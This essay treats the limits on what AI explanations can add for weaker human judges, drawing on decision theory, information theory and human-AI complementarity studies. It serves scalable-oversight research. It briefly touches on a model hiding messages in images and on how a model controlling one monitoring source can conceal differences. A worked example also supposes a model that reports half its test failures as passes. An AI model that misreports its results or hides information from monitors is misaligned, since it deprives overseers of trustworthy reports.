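# What explanations can add when people judge more capable AI systems: limits from the value of information

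## A weaker judge, a stronger model and an explanation

AI systems now give people answers they could not have produced themselves, and people must still decide whether to use those answers. Most of these systems can also explain an answer by giving reasons, evidence, a derivation, or replies to further questions. Whether an explanation helps a person tell right answers from wrong ones is partly a mathematical question, because information theory and decision theory limit what any message can add to what its reader already has. It is also an empirical question, because people and AI models often use messages poorly.

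A software engineer who reviews changes to a payment program might ask an AI model to fix a fault that sometimes charges a customer twice. The model returns four hundred lines of altered code in a part of the program where she has never worked. She could not have written the change herself. She has perhaps twenty minutes to accept or reject it, and the model offers to explain why it works.

Her position is common. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had committed to doubling the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026 that number was 2.09 times its level before the mandate. A reviewer's working hours don't double too, so even a very good engineer may be weaker than the model in the twenty minutes she can spare.

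The engineer is the judge here, though a less capable AI model could take her place. The question is how to stop the double charge, the answer is the altered code, and the explanation is anything the model supplies beyond that code. Correctness is whether the code repairs the fault without causing another, the one thing she needs to know and cannot see. Her payoff depends on correctness and on her decision. An explanation may also teach her something about payment systems or reassure her, but it changes her payoff only if it changes what she accepts.

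### Knowing more and computing more

A model can be more capable than its judge because it has facts that she lacks. It may have run the program on a test server, or read six months of error logs that she has never opened. It can also be more capable because it can work out things that she cannot. She may have the code and the specification on her screen, and together they may determine whether the change works, but she may still not know the answer, just as someone can see all the digits of a number without knowing whether it is prime.

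Mathematics has the purest cases of this kind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Whether an argument in one of them is valid depends only on the manuscript and the mathematics it builds on, so a referee with access to both has all the relevant facts. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) calls the release a pollution of mathematics. That verdict is harsh, but it is hard to dispute the observation behind it, that human attention is scarce and dense proofs take a lot of it.

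The gap in computing can be limited to the reasoning behind one answer. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page from an online encyclopedia with many early articles on AI alignment, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A model solves the puzzle and gives the judge only some of the cells it filled in. The judge wants to reward the model if those cells belong to some full solution. She is the better solver and can see every cell she was given, but the solutions she finds on her own mostly disagree with the model's cells, so she still can't tell whether those cells fit a different solution. She lacks the particular line of thought that produced the model's grid. If the model gives her the remaining cells, she can check the rows, columns and boxes in a minute or two.

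Some gaps are harder to close. In another of Arbital's examples, the model must produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden message, and the judge cannot tell a clean picture from one that hides a message. A commenter on the page points out that a short demonstration can prove that a picture contains a message, but not that it contains none.

The two kinds of gap call for different kinds of explanation. A report from the model that the new code passed every test gives the engineer new information only if it is true, and she can't confirm it from what is on her screen. A line-by-line explanation of why two requests can never both reach the payment step saves her the work of reasoning it out herself, and she can check it against the code without trusting the model.

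Real explanations often mix the two, and some of what a model has learned in training is hard to assign to either. A model trained on many thousands of similar programs may classify a certain pattern of code as likely to fail. The engineer could in principle read those programs too, but she never will, so for her the link between that pattern and failure is another fact that she lacks and cannot confirm.

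### What an explanation is worth

In decision theory, the value of a signal is how much it improves a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply this idea to explanations in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They define the value of information as the best expected payoff a decision-maker can reach with a signal, minus the best she can reach without it.

Suppose the engineer knows from experience that 80% of the model's changes of this kind are right. Accepting a right change is worth +1, accepting a wrong one is worth −3 because customers lose money, and rejecting is worth 0. Without an explanation, the expected value of accepting a change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. That is better than rejecting, so she accepts every change. Accepting is better than rejecting whenever she thinks the change has more than a 75% chance of being right.

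Suppose the model now explains each change, and she notes only whether the explanation looks clear to her. Suppose also that explanations look clear for 90% of right changes and 30% of wrong ones. Then 72% of all changes are right and have a clear explanation (0.8 × 0.9), and 6% are wrong and have a clear one (0.2 × 0.3). The table gives the full calculation for this signal and for a weaker one, with rates of 55% and 45%.

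| Rates for right and wrong answers | Explanation looks | Share of all changes: right | Share of all changes: wrong | Chance that the change is right | Contribution to expected payoff if she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | clear | 0.72 | 0.06 | 92% | +0.54 |
| 90% and 30% | unclear | 0.08 | 0.14 | 36% | −0.34 |
| 55% and 45% | clear | 0.44 | 0.09 | 83% | +0.17 |
| 55% and 45% | unclear | 0.36 | 0.11 | 77% | +0.03 |

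With the stronger signal, she should accept the clear cases and reject the unclear ones. This raises her expected value from 0.2 to 0.54, so the explanation is worth 0.34. No explanation could be worth more to her than perfect information. If she knew for certain which changes were right, she would accept exactly those and her expected value would be 0.8, a gain of 0.6.

The weaker signal is worth nothing. A clear explanation raises her belief to 83% and an unclear one lowers it to 77%, but both figures are above 75%, so she accepts either way, as she would have with no explanation. She may feel better informed, and in a sense she is, but her payoff is the same.

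That value of zero depends on the stakes as well as the signal. If the loss from a wrong change were 3.5 instead of 3, she would need to be about 78% sure that a change was right before accepting it. The unclear cases would then fall just short of that threshold, and the same weak signal would be worth 0.025. Guo and colleagues give a medical example with the same structure, in which a doctor should perform a biopsy only if the probability of disease exceeds a threshold. Evidence that changes the probability without moving it across the threshold does not help the patient, because the doctor's decision stays the same.

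The value of information is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the signal and choose as she would have without it (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, 2026). But actual judges sometimes act on signals they should ignore. If the engineer treats the weak signal as if it were the strong one and rejects every unclear change, she expects 0.17, which is 0.03 less than without an explanation. Amin and colleagues therefore split the effect of AI assistance into the value of the added information and a penalty for using it badly, so assistance does harm whenever the penalty is larger.

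The rates in the example should also be treated with some caution, because they depend on the particular model and reader. If a more fluent model still makes 90% of its right answers look clear, but makes 60% of its wrong answers look clear instead of 30%, the value of the explanation drops from 0.34 to 0.16. The value reaches zero when about 87% of wrong answers look clear. The engineer would notice no change in any single explanation she reads.

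### How much an explanation tells about correctness

The value of information depends on payoffs, which differ from one judge to the next. A measure that leaves payoffs out is conditional mutual information: how much one quantity tells about another once a third is already known. Write C for correctness, E for the explanation, Q for the question and A for the answer. Then

I(C; E | Q, A) = H(C | Q, A) − H(C | Q, A, E),

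where H stands for the uncertainty about correctness, in bits, that remains given whatever follows the bar. The formula compares the uncertainty left when the judge has the question and the answer with the uncertainty left when she has the explanation as well. If she has knowledge of her own that bears on the matter, it joins Q and A behind the bar in every term.

Conditioning on the answer matters because an explanation can predict errors without adding to what the answer already shows. Suppose that long changes are wrong more often than short ones, and that the model writes long explanations for long changes. The length of an explanation then predicts errors, but the engineer can already see how long the change is, so she may learn nothing more from the length of the explanation. A study that correlated explanations with correctness without controlling for the answers would therefore overstate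 how much information the explanations add.

In the worked example, an 80% chance of being right corresponds to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The stronger signal removes about 0.21 bits of that and the weaker one about 0.005, so the weaker signal carries some information even though its value to the engineer is zero. Amin and colleagues note that a signal's value equals its mutual information with the truth when the judge must state a probability and is penalized by the logarithmic score, a standard rule that penalizes confident errors heavily. Whatever the payoffs, an explanation with zero conditional mutual information has no value to a judge who reasons correctly from what she has, because it leaves every probability unchanged. The converse can fail for payoffs other than the logarithmic score, as the weaker signal shows.

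The earlier distinction between knowing more and computing more matters here. Suppose correctness follows from the code and the specification alone. A judge with unlimited computing power would then have no uncertainty left after reading them, so H(C | Q, A) would be zero and no explanation could reduce it. Guo and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, for any explanation derived entirely from material the judge already has.

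The engineer's 80% is therefore the probability for a bounded judge, one with limited time, skill or computing power. An ideal reasoner would reach a different probability from the same screen. The engineer has taken in only that this is a familiar kind of change from a familiar model, and the 0.72 bits measure her uncertainty given that information. An explanation can be worth 0.34 to her even if it is worth nothing to the ideal reasoner.

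### Where the question came from

Two groups of researchers came to this problem separately. One group studied decision support, in which a program advises a doctor or a moderator who makes the final choice. Many designers hoped explanations would let people catch the program's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system gave an explanation made no significant difference.

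Most of those systems were older classifiers, whose explanations might be a few highlighted words. The same researchers later repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which drew on 420 papers. It found that people gained more over working alone in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). This result is more hopeful, but it is weak evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many other ways that the analysis cannot separate. The combined teams still did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

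The other group came from AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Current training methods rely on human feedback to make a model more likely to produce the outputs people favour. Once people can no longer tell a good output from one that merely looks good, training reinforces both equally. Scalable oversight is the task of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Explanations are an obvious approach, as is debate, in which a second model argues against the first.

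To test such ideas, experimenters need a judge who is weaker than the model. Some create a gap in facts by giving the models a text and hiding it from the judge. Others hide nothing and choose a less capable judge. Carro and colleagues used the second approach, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing before lay people and weaker models. Even that design does not isolate a gap in computing ability, because its questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and a lay judge lacks facts about these as well as skill. This matters because a method that helps a judge who is missing a text may not help one who has the text but cannot follow it.

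## When an explanation cannot add information to the answer

Suppose the engineer's model receives the fault report, writes the four hundred lines, and then writes its explanation by rereading the report and the code, without running tests or opening logs. A judge who has the same report and code and reasons perfectly provably gains nothing from that explanation, however clear or detailed it is. An explanation can help a judge only if at least one of these premises fails.

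### The proof

We can write the explanation as E = g(Q, A, N), where g is a fixed rule and N is random noise, such as the random draws a language model makes as it picks each word. N is independent of the question Q, the answer A and whether A is correct. The judge sees Q and A, knows how often answers like this one are right, and can carry out any calculation.

Take one particular question and answer. With those two fixed, only the noise can still vary the explanation. The noise has no connection with correctness, so any given text is exactly as likely to appear under a right answer as under a wrong one:

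P(E | Q, A, right) = P(E | Q, A, wrong).

By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds after reading the text equal her odds before reading it times the ratio of these two probabilities. The ratio is 1, so a judge who started at 80% stays at 80%. The same holds for every text the model could have written. Her uncertainty H(C | Q, A, E) therefore equals H(C | Q, A), and the conditional mutual information is zero. Her best decision is the same whatever she reads, so her best expected payoff can't rise.

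Follow-up questions do not help this judge either. Each reply depends only on the question, the answer, her own words and more noise, and she already has all of these except the noise.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state the general form in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. No transformation of data X, deterministic or random, can produce a Y that carries more information about a source W than X does. In symbols, I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

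In the earlier case of long and short changes, suppose half the model's changes are short, and that 95% of the short ones and 65% of the long ones are right, so the overall rate is again 80%. Suppose also that explanations look clear for 90% of short changes and 30% of long ones, whether or not the change is right. Someone who saw only whether the explanation was clear would estimate that a change has about an 88% chance of being right if its explanation is clear and about 69% if it is unclear. With the earlier payoffs (+1 for accepting a right change, −3 for accepting a wrong one), accepting only the changes with clear explanations would yield an average of 0.30 per proposed change, against 0.20 for accepting everything.

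The engineer can see how long each change is. She accepts the short changes and rejects the long ones, which gives her an expected payoff of 0.40. She puts the chance that a change is correct at 95% if it is short and 65% if it is long, whether or not the explanation is clear. Clarity therefore adds nothing to her expected payoff, although it would add 0.10 for someone who could see nothing else.

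### Garbling and the value of a chest X-ray

In that example, clarity is a garbling of length: anyone who knew the length of a change could reproduce the clarity signal by tossing a coin weighted according to that length. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one signal is at least as valuable as a second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. His theorem extends the result from information measured in bits to payoffs of any kind.

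Guo and colleagues use it to prove the result for explanations of predictive models. Their Proposition 1 concerns a decision-maker who has the features of a case (a patient's X-ray, for instance), a model's prediction, and an explanation that is a function of the two. She could compute the explanation herself from the features and the prediction, so adding it to them produces only a garbling of what she had. She could also throw the explanation away, so what she had is a garbling of the larger bundle. Each bundle is therefore worth at least as much as the other, which means that they are worth the same:

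R(features, prediction, explanation) = R(features, prediction),

where R is the best expected payoff that the information allows.

If the features include everything the model used, the prediction also adds no information, because it is a function of those features. A judge who met these conditions would have no use for the model. Given the fault report and the program, the engineer would already have all the information in the model's answer. Guo and colleagues accept this consequence. In their view, anyone who offers people such explanations assumes that people fall short of the ideal, and the ideal is a useful benchmark for measuring how far short they fall.

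This benchmark, the theoretic value of explanation, is the best expected payoff with the features minus the best expected payoff with no information about the individual case. The formula doesn't depend on any particular explanation, so it measures how much an agent could gain by using the features well. If the figure is close to zero, a researcher can predict before running a study that explanations will do little for an agent who already makes the best uninformed choice.

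In the medical example, which uses hospital records with chest X-rays, a doctor decides whether to perform an invasive test for a heart condition. Testing a patient who has it scores 1, testing one who doesn't scores 0, and not testing scores 0.5. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly 25% of what the doctor could expect without looking at individual patients, which leaves some room for explanations to help.

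Guo and colleagues also measured the value of four kinds of explanation to an agent who sees nothing else. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, score how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The other two show a similar case from the data, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. The example cases were worth more than the feature scores, but all four were worth much less than 0.12. A doctor given even the best of them would still need the X-ray, and a doctor who read the X-ray perfectly would gain nothing from any of them.

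The 0.12 is probably an underestimate. Every X-ray is different, so an idealized agent with the raw images could memorize which image went with which outcome. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues sorted the images into clusters and estimated the value of the cluster labels instead. A cluster label is a garbling of the image, so by Blackwell's theorem the full images are worth at least as much as the labels, apart from sampling error.

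### A judge who sees only part of the input

The engineer rarely has all the information the model has. Let V be what she sees, which is the answer and the visible part of the input, and let U be what she does not see. The model now writes its explanation from V, U and independent noise. The explanation may then add information, but the proof still gives an upper limit on how much.

The chain rule for information states that two messages together carry what one carries plus what the other adds to it. Applied to U and E in both orders, it gives

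I(C; U, E | V) = I(C; U | V) + I(C; E | V, U)

I(C; U, E | V) = I(C; E | V) + I(C; U | V, E).

The last term of the upper line is zero, because someone who had both V and U would have everything the explanation comes from. The last term of the lower line is never negative. Therefore

I(C; E | V) ≤ I(C; U | V).

The explanation can add at most as much information as seeing the unseen part, U, would have added. By Blackwell's theorem, it also can't raise the judge's expected payoff more than seeing U directly would.

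Suppose the model ran the new code on a test server, but the engineer can't see the log. The tests pass for 95% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones. The model reports every pass truthfully but describes half of the failures as passes, and she knows this. The table compares that report with the log and with perfect knowledge.

| What she learns besides the code | Best expected payoff | Value | Bits about correctness |
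|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| The model's report of the log | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| The log itself | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Whether the change is right | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

No explanation based on the code and the log can be worth more than 0.44 to a perfect reasoner, however it is worded. The report is worth half of that because it hides half of the failures. If it described every failure as a pass, it would be worth nothing, but the limit would still be 0.44 because the limit depends only on what information the model could pass on.

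The ceiling also depends on what the judge has already learned from the answer. If the model read the log before it wrote the code, some of what the log shows may already be visible in the code, leaving less for the explanation to add.

U is hard to determine for a language model. Guo and colleagues study explanations that are fixed functions of the features and the prediction, and their ideal agent already knows how features and outcomes are related. A language model that explains a payment fix may draw on the payment provider's documentation, which was in its training data but which the engineer never read. That documentation belongs in U even though nobody attached it to the question. The zero result therefore applies most directly to explanations such as feature scores. For a language model, it holds only when the model has no relevant information that the judge lacks. This is difficult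 to establish, and the ceiling may be as high as the full 0.72 bits.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar limit without using probabilities. Mahran describes each observer by the situations it cannot tell apart, and proves that an additional monitor helps only if it can distinguish two situations that no existing monitor can. If a sound change and a faulty one look identical in everything the engineer can see, an explanation can distinguish them only if it depends on something that differs between them and the model lets that difference show. The model controls the text of the explanation, but not a log that the engineer's own server sends her. Mahran shows that if an evaluator compares such sources, a model that controls one of them can hide only differences that none of the others reveal.

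### Why a proof seems to carry no information

The result looks absurd in mathematics. Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime and answers that it is not. The question and answer alone determine whether the model is correct, so H(C | Q, A) is zero, and a perfect reasoner learns nothing when the model adds that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The same argument applies to a two-hundred-page proof of a deep theorem.

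Philosophers met this difficulty long before AI supervision. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, trace it to the idea that a statement carries more information the less probable it is. A logical truth has probability 1, so it carries none. A conclusion follows validly from premises exactly when "if these premises, then this conclusion" is a logical truth, so no valid deduction can add information to its premises. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction, and asked what point logic and mathematics would have if deduction never added information. Michael Dummett noted that anyone who accepted a theory's axioms would then know all its theorems, which he called nonsense.

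One reply, from Carl Hempel, is that a theorem asserts nothing beyond its axioms and is new only psychologically, because people had not noticed what they were committed to. He seems right that the novelty is in the reader, but this doesn't explain why noticing is so hard. Wittgenstein thought that a suitable notation would let people recognize every valid inference just by looking at it. A truth table does this for simple logic by listing every combination of true and false for the elementary statements. But the table doubles in length with each added statement, so thirty statements need more than a billion rows. For the richer logic in which mathematicians usually work, no mechanical procedure can decide every case.

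D'Agostino and Floridi conclude that deduction is informative in proportion to the work it takes. They measure that work by what they call virtual information, meaning assumptions that the premises don't contain and that the reasoner makes temporarily. For example, to prove by cases that a customer is never charged twice, an engineer assumes that the first request has locked the payment record and works out what follows, then assumes that it hasn't and does the same. Inferences that need no such assumptions are easy, and a computer can check them in time that grows with the square of their size. Each further level of nested assumptions takes more work. If an explanation lays out the right cases, the engineer doesn't have to search for them.

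Finzi and colleagues find the same conflict in computer science. The game-playing program AlphaZero started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. The data-processing inequality implies that this training added no information to the rules and the algorithm. They trace the paradox to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation, and they assume an observer with limited time instead. Their clearest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string. If a 128-bit key produces a million-bit string, an observer with unlimited computation has at most 128 bits of uncertainty about the string. They prove that the uncertainty is close to the string's full length for an observer limited to feasible computations. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers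 believe but nobody has proved.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a measure that fits the judge better. It starts with the set of prediction rules an observer can use. The paper calls this set V, but we call it F here to distinguish it from the visible input above. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty, under the logarithmic score, that any rule in F can achieve. Usable information is how much that penalty falls when a signal becomes available. It equals ordinary mutual information if F contains every possible rule, but the two can differ widely if F contains only the rules a person can apply in twenty minutes.

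Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key everyone knows. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions carry the same mutual information about the subject of the message. A human reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the text. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. The *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, rejects that description because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description is more accurate, since the inequality limits only mutual information, which decryption does not increase.

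The answer about 8,051 shows the difference. Suppose the engineer cannot factor such numbers in the time she has, and knows only that the model's answers of "not prime" are right 80% of the time, which leaves her with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Suppose also that the model always gives two factors greater than 1, and that they are genuine whenever its answer is right. She multiplies them on paper. A matching product proves that the number is not prime, and under these assumptions a mismatch means that it is prime. The explanation therefore removes all 0.72 bits, although its mutual information with correctness, given the question and answer, is zero.

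The zero result for proofs depends on what the theorem assumes about the reader. It gives no reason to think that proofs are useless, or that every mathematical explanation is useful. A number's factors help the reader because multiplying them is much easier than finding them. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, calls this kind of aid a certificate. A long argument whose steps she can't follow wouldn't help her.

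### A verdict needs only one bit

An answer is either right or wrong, so a judge can have at most one bit of uncertainty about whether it is right. If a model always reported correctly on its own work, and the engineer had good reason to believe it, adding the word "right" or "wrong" to an answer would remove that uncertainty. The word would be worth 0.60 to her, the same as perfect information. If the model added "right" to every answer, the word would be worth nothing.

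A one-word verdict fits in any message, so message length seldom limits the judge. She needs either a reason to believe the verdict or a way to check it, and most of a useful explanation supplies one or the other. A way to check can be as short as the four digits in the factors of 8,051, while a proof may take two hundred pages. Length does become a problem when she has to read all of it in twenty minutes, but the limit then is her time to check.

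*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) does not contradict this, although it treats a person who gives feedback to an AI system as a channel of limited capacity and argues that the limit often binds. It concerns information flowing from people to the system, which has to learn what they want across many situations. That can take a great deal of information, whereas a verdict on one finished answer takes at most one bit.

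### Where the remaining value can come from

An explanation can improve a judge's decisions by giving her a fact she did not have, such as the contents of the test log. If it helps only in this way, it is worth at most as much as the fact itself, and it is worth that much only if it passes the fact on intact and she can rely on it.

The judge's own knowledge can raise the ceiling. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes two random bits, where the outcome depends on whether they differ. Either bit alone is worthless for predicting the outcome, but together they determine it. If the judge holds one bit and the model reports the other, she can work out the outcome, though an analyst who left out her bit would compute a ceiling of zero. Every term must therefore be conditioned on her private knowledge. Even with that knowledge,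 a perfect reasoner gains no information from an explanation that the model derives only from the question and the answer, because she already has both. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's human-complementary value addresses a related question by comparing the available information with what people's unaided decisions already reflect.

The explanation may instead save the decision-maker work. Guo, Ustun and Hullman distinguish several ways a real decision-maker can fall short. She may take in the features only imprecisely, in which case a summary can lead her to the same belief with less effort. She may hold sensible beliefs but choose badly under time pressure, in which case an explanation can help her see when to trust the prediction. If she has no idea how features or predictions relate to the truth, she has nothing to test an explanation against, so the explanation would have to state outright how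 likely the answer is to be right.

An explanation can improve people's judgments even when it contains no insight. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a classifier raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (95% interval 3 to 10). Random highlighting depends only on the text and noise, so a perfect reader would learn nothing from it. Perhaps the highlighting made people read more carefully, but the reanalysis does not establish why it helped.

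## What the judge knows that the model does not

Although the engineer lacks some of the model's information, she also has facts that are unavailable to the model. She may know which customers complained, what the finance department agreed to last spring, or which warehouse a file came from. Because of this knowledge, an explanation can help her judge whether the answer is right even when it would not help a stranger at all.

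Suppose she asks the model for the total shipping charge on a year's orders. A warehouse sends the file of weights straight to the model, and the weight column has no unit. Half of the company's warehouses use kilograms and the rest use pounds. She knows which unit this warehouse uses, but the model lacks that information, so it assumes kilograms for half of such files and pounds for the other half. It returns a single total, which could plausibly have come from either assumption. The total is right if the model assumed the unit the warehouse uses.

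The judge's knowledge of the warehouse alone leaves a 50% chance that the total is right. An explanation that the calculation assumed metric units also leaves it at 50% for anyone who doesn't know the warehouse. Someone who knows both facts can tell for certain whether the total is right. The two facts together therefore provide one bit of information about correctness, although each provides zero bits alone.

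With the earlier payoffs (+1 for accepting a right answer, −3 for accepting a wrong one), accepting at 50% has an expected value of −1, so without the explanation she would reject every total and get 0. With it, she accepts only the half that are right and averages 0.5 per total. A colleague who has never dealt with that warehouse would gain nothing from the same explanation.

The explanation is worth less if she can predict the model's assumption. If the model assumes kilograms for 90% of files, she can accept totals from the metric warehouses, reject the others and get 0.30 without reading the explanation. The explanation then adds only 0.20.

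She could also have stated the unit in her question, but only if she had realized that it was missing and that it mattered. She knows thousands of things about her company, and a good explanation shows her which of them this answer depends on.

### Substitutes and complements

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives a general account of how signals combine. Two signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes, since both help predict rain in much the same way. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and neither figure alone shows how close they are.

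With R again standing for the best expected payoff, signals A and B are substitutes if

R(A, B) − R(A) ≤ R(B) − R(nothing),

and complements if the inequality runs the other way. In the shipping example the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0. Chen and Waggoner also define stricter versions, in which the inequality must still hold when the decision-maker learns only part of a signal.

Whether two signals are substitutes depends on both the signals and the decision. Suppose two models each explain the engineer's code change, and the clarity of one explanation is unrelated to the clarity of the other, both among right changes and among wrong ones. If each explanation looks clear for 90% of right changes and 30% of wrong ones, the first is worth 0.34 to her and the second adds only 0.05, so they are substitutes. If the rates are 55% and 45%, either explanation alone is worth nothing, as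 before. But when both look unclear, her belief that the change is right falls to 73%, below the 75% she needs, and she rejects it. Together they are worth about 0.02, so they are barely complements, although both pairs are substitutes when measured in bits.

Chen and Waggoner asked whether any pair of signals, apart from trivial cases, would be substitutes in every decision problem, and their results were mostly negative. Whether an explanation duplicates what judges know can therefore depend on the stakes, so a designer can't settle the question once for every decision.

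Complements also limit what a judge can learn by comparing her confidence with the model's. Research that began with Robert Aumann's agreement theorem studies two ideal reasoners who exchange estimates until they agree. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a result by Frongillo and others that if the reasoners' signals are substitutes in a particular sense, then reasoners who nearly agree are also close to the truth. Without that condition, they can agree and still be far from the truth. In the shipping example, the engineer and the model would both estimate 50%, so they would agree immediately and learn nothing from the exchange.

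They can even agree confidently and still be wrong. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example where Alice and Bob each hold a private bit and want to know whether the two bits differ. Both also see a coin flip. After heads, the bits match 90% of the time, and after tails, they differ 90% of the time. Alice and Bob immediately give the same estimate of the chance that the bits differ, either 10% or 90%, but the answer it favors is wrong one time in ten. If they showed each other their bits, they would always be right. A model's confidence score is like their estimate, and an explanation can add the kind of private information that the estimate leaves out.

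### Measuring what people's decisions leave out

An explanation adds little if it repeats information the judge already uses. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore define human-complementary value, the attainable gain that people's own decisions do not already capture. To estimate it, a researcher has people decide a set of cases without explanations. The researcher then treats those decisions as a signal and works out the best payoff an ideal agent could reach from them, given how often each decision goes with each outcome. The human-complementary value is the best payoff from the full features of the case minus that figure. The explanation's own share is

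R(decisions, explanation) − R(decisions).

Suppose the engineer, reading code unaided, accepts 85% of right changes and 55% of wrong ones. An ideal agent who saw only her decisions would follow them and get 0.35. With only the test log from the previous section, the agent would get 0.64. Suppose also that her decisions are unrelated to the test results among right changes and among wrong ones. Then the agent would still get 0.64 with both, because at these payoffs it accepts every change that passes the tests, whatever she decided. The log therefore adds 0.29 to her decisions, compared with the 0.44 it adds for someone with no view of her own, and her decisions add nothing to the log.

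People may also know things that the dataset omits. Guo, Ustun and Hullman test for this by adding people's decisions to the model's features and checking whether the best payoff rises. If it does, people had information that the features lacked, and the higher payoff becomes the upper bound.

This check assumes that people's decisions reflect everything they know, which is not true in the shipping example. Without an explanation, the engineer rejects every total, whether the warehouse uses kilograms or pounds. Because her decisions never vary, they contain no information about what she knows, and the method estimates the explanation's value as zero when its true value to her is 0.5. The method can therefore miss the strongest complements. Guo, Hartline and colleagues give credit to signals that are useful only in combination by averaging what each signal adds to every combination of the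 others, but they note that this covers only recorded signals. A researcher who suspects a case like this would have to ask the judges what they know and add their answers to the data.

The measure helps explain some past results. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighted words and similar example reviews carried roughly 26% to 39% of what was left, and the examples raised accuracy by 8 points, nearly as much as the highlighting. In a second experiment, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, most of the explanations had almost no human-complementary value, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 points to +1. But two experiments are a small test, and the measure can't account for the gain from random highlighting.

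In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 421 people who estimated house prices. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, which made them hard to interpret. One model used all six facts, with noise added. Another used only the four that people could read. The two models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%, but the first had more information to add to people's estimates.

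People using the first model cut their error by 6.2 percentage points and people using the second by 6.0, a difference too small to mean much. The type of explanation made a clearer difference. With a standard display of how much each feature moved the first model's prediction, people cut their error by 5.9 points, about the same as with no explanation. When the display also highlighted the features that supplied information missing from human guesses, they cut it by 6.9 points. The researchers built the missing information into the task and could calculate it from earlier guesses, so the result shows that such an explanation can work under favourable conditions.

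People don't always use information that could help them. Guo, Wu and colleagues also analysed an experiment on deepfakes (videos altered by AI) in which people saw a model's predictions. The predictions alone contained about 65% of the attainable value, and unaided human decisions contained about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

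Complementarity means that people and a model together do better than either alone. It requires errors that are at least partly decorrelated, so that people are sometimes right where the model is wrong. It also requires some way to find those cases. Confidence-based routing uses the model's confidence for this, keeping its answer when confidence is high and asking people when it is low. The resulting accuracy is

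model's accuracy + share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them).

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate, and trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence. The majority verdict was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual raters from an online pool, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

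On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority was instead more accurate than the model, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Those sentences were about 15% of the total, so sending them to people added 1.6 points and brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which probably overstates the gain slightly, although other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the model alone.

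They then showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output on the doubtful sentences. The table gives individual accuracy for three of these groups. The paper does not report the 45%, which follows from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
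| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

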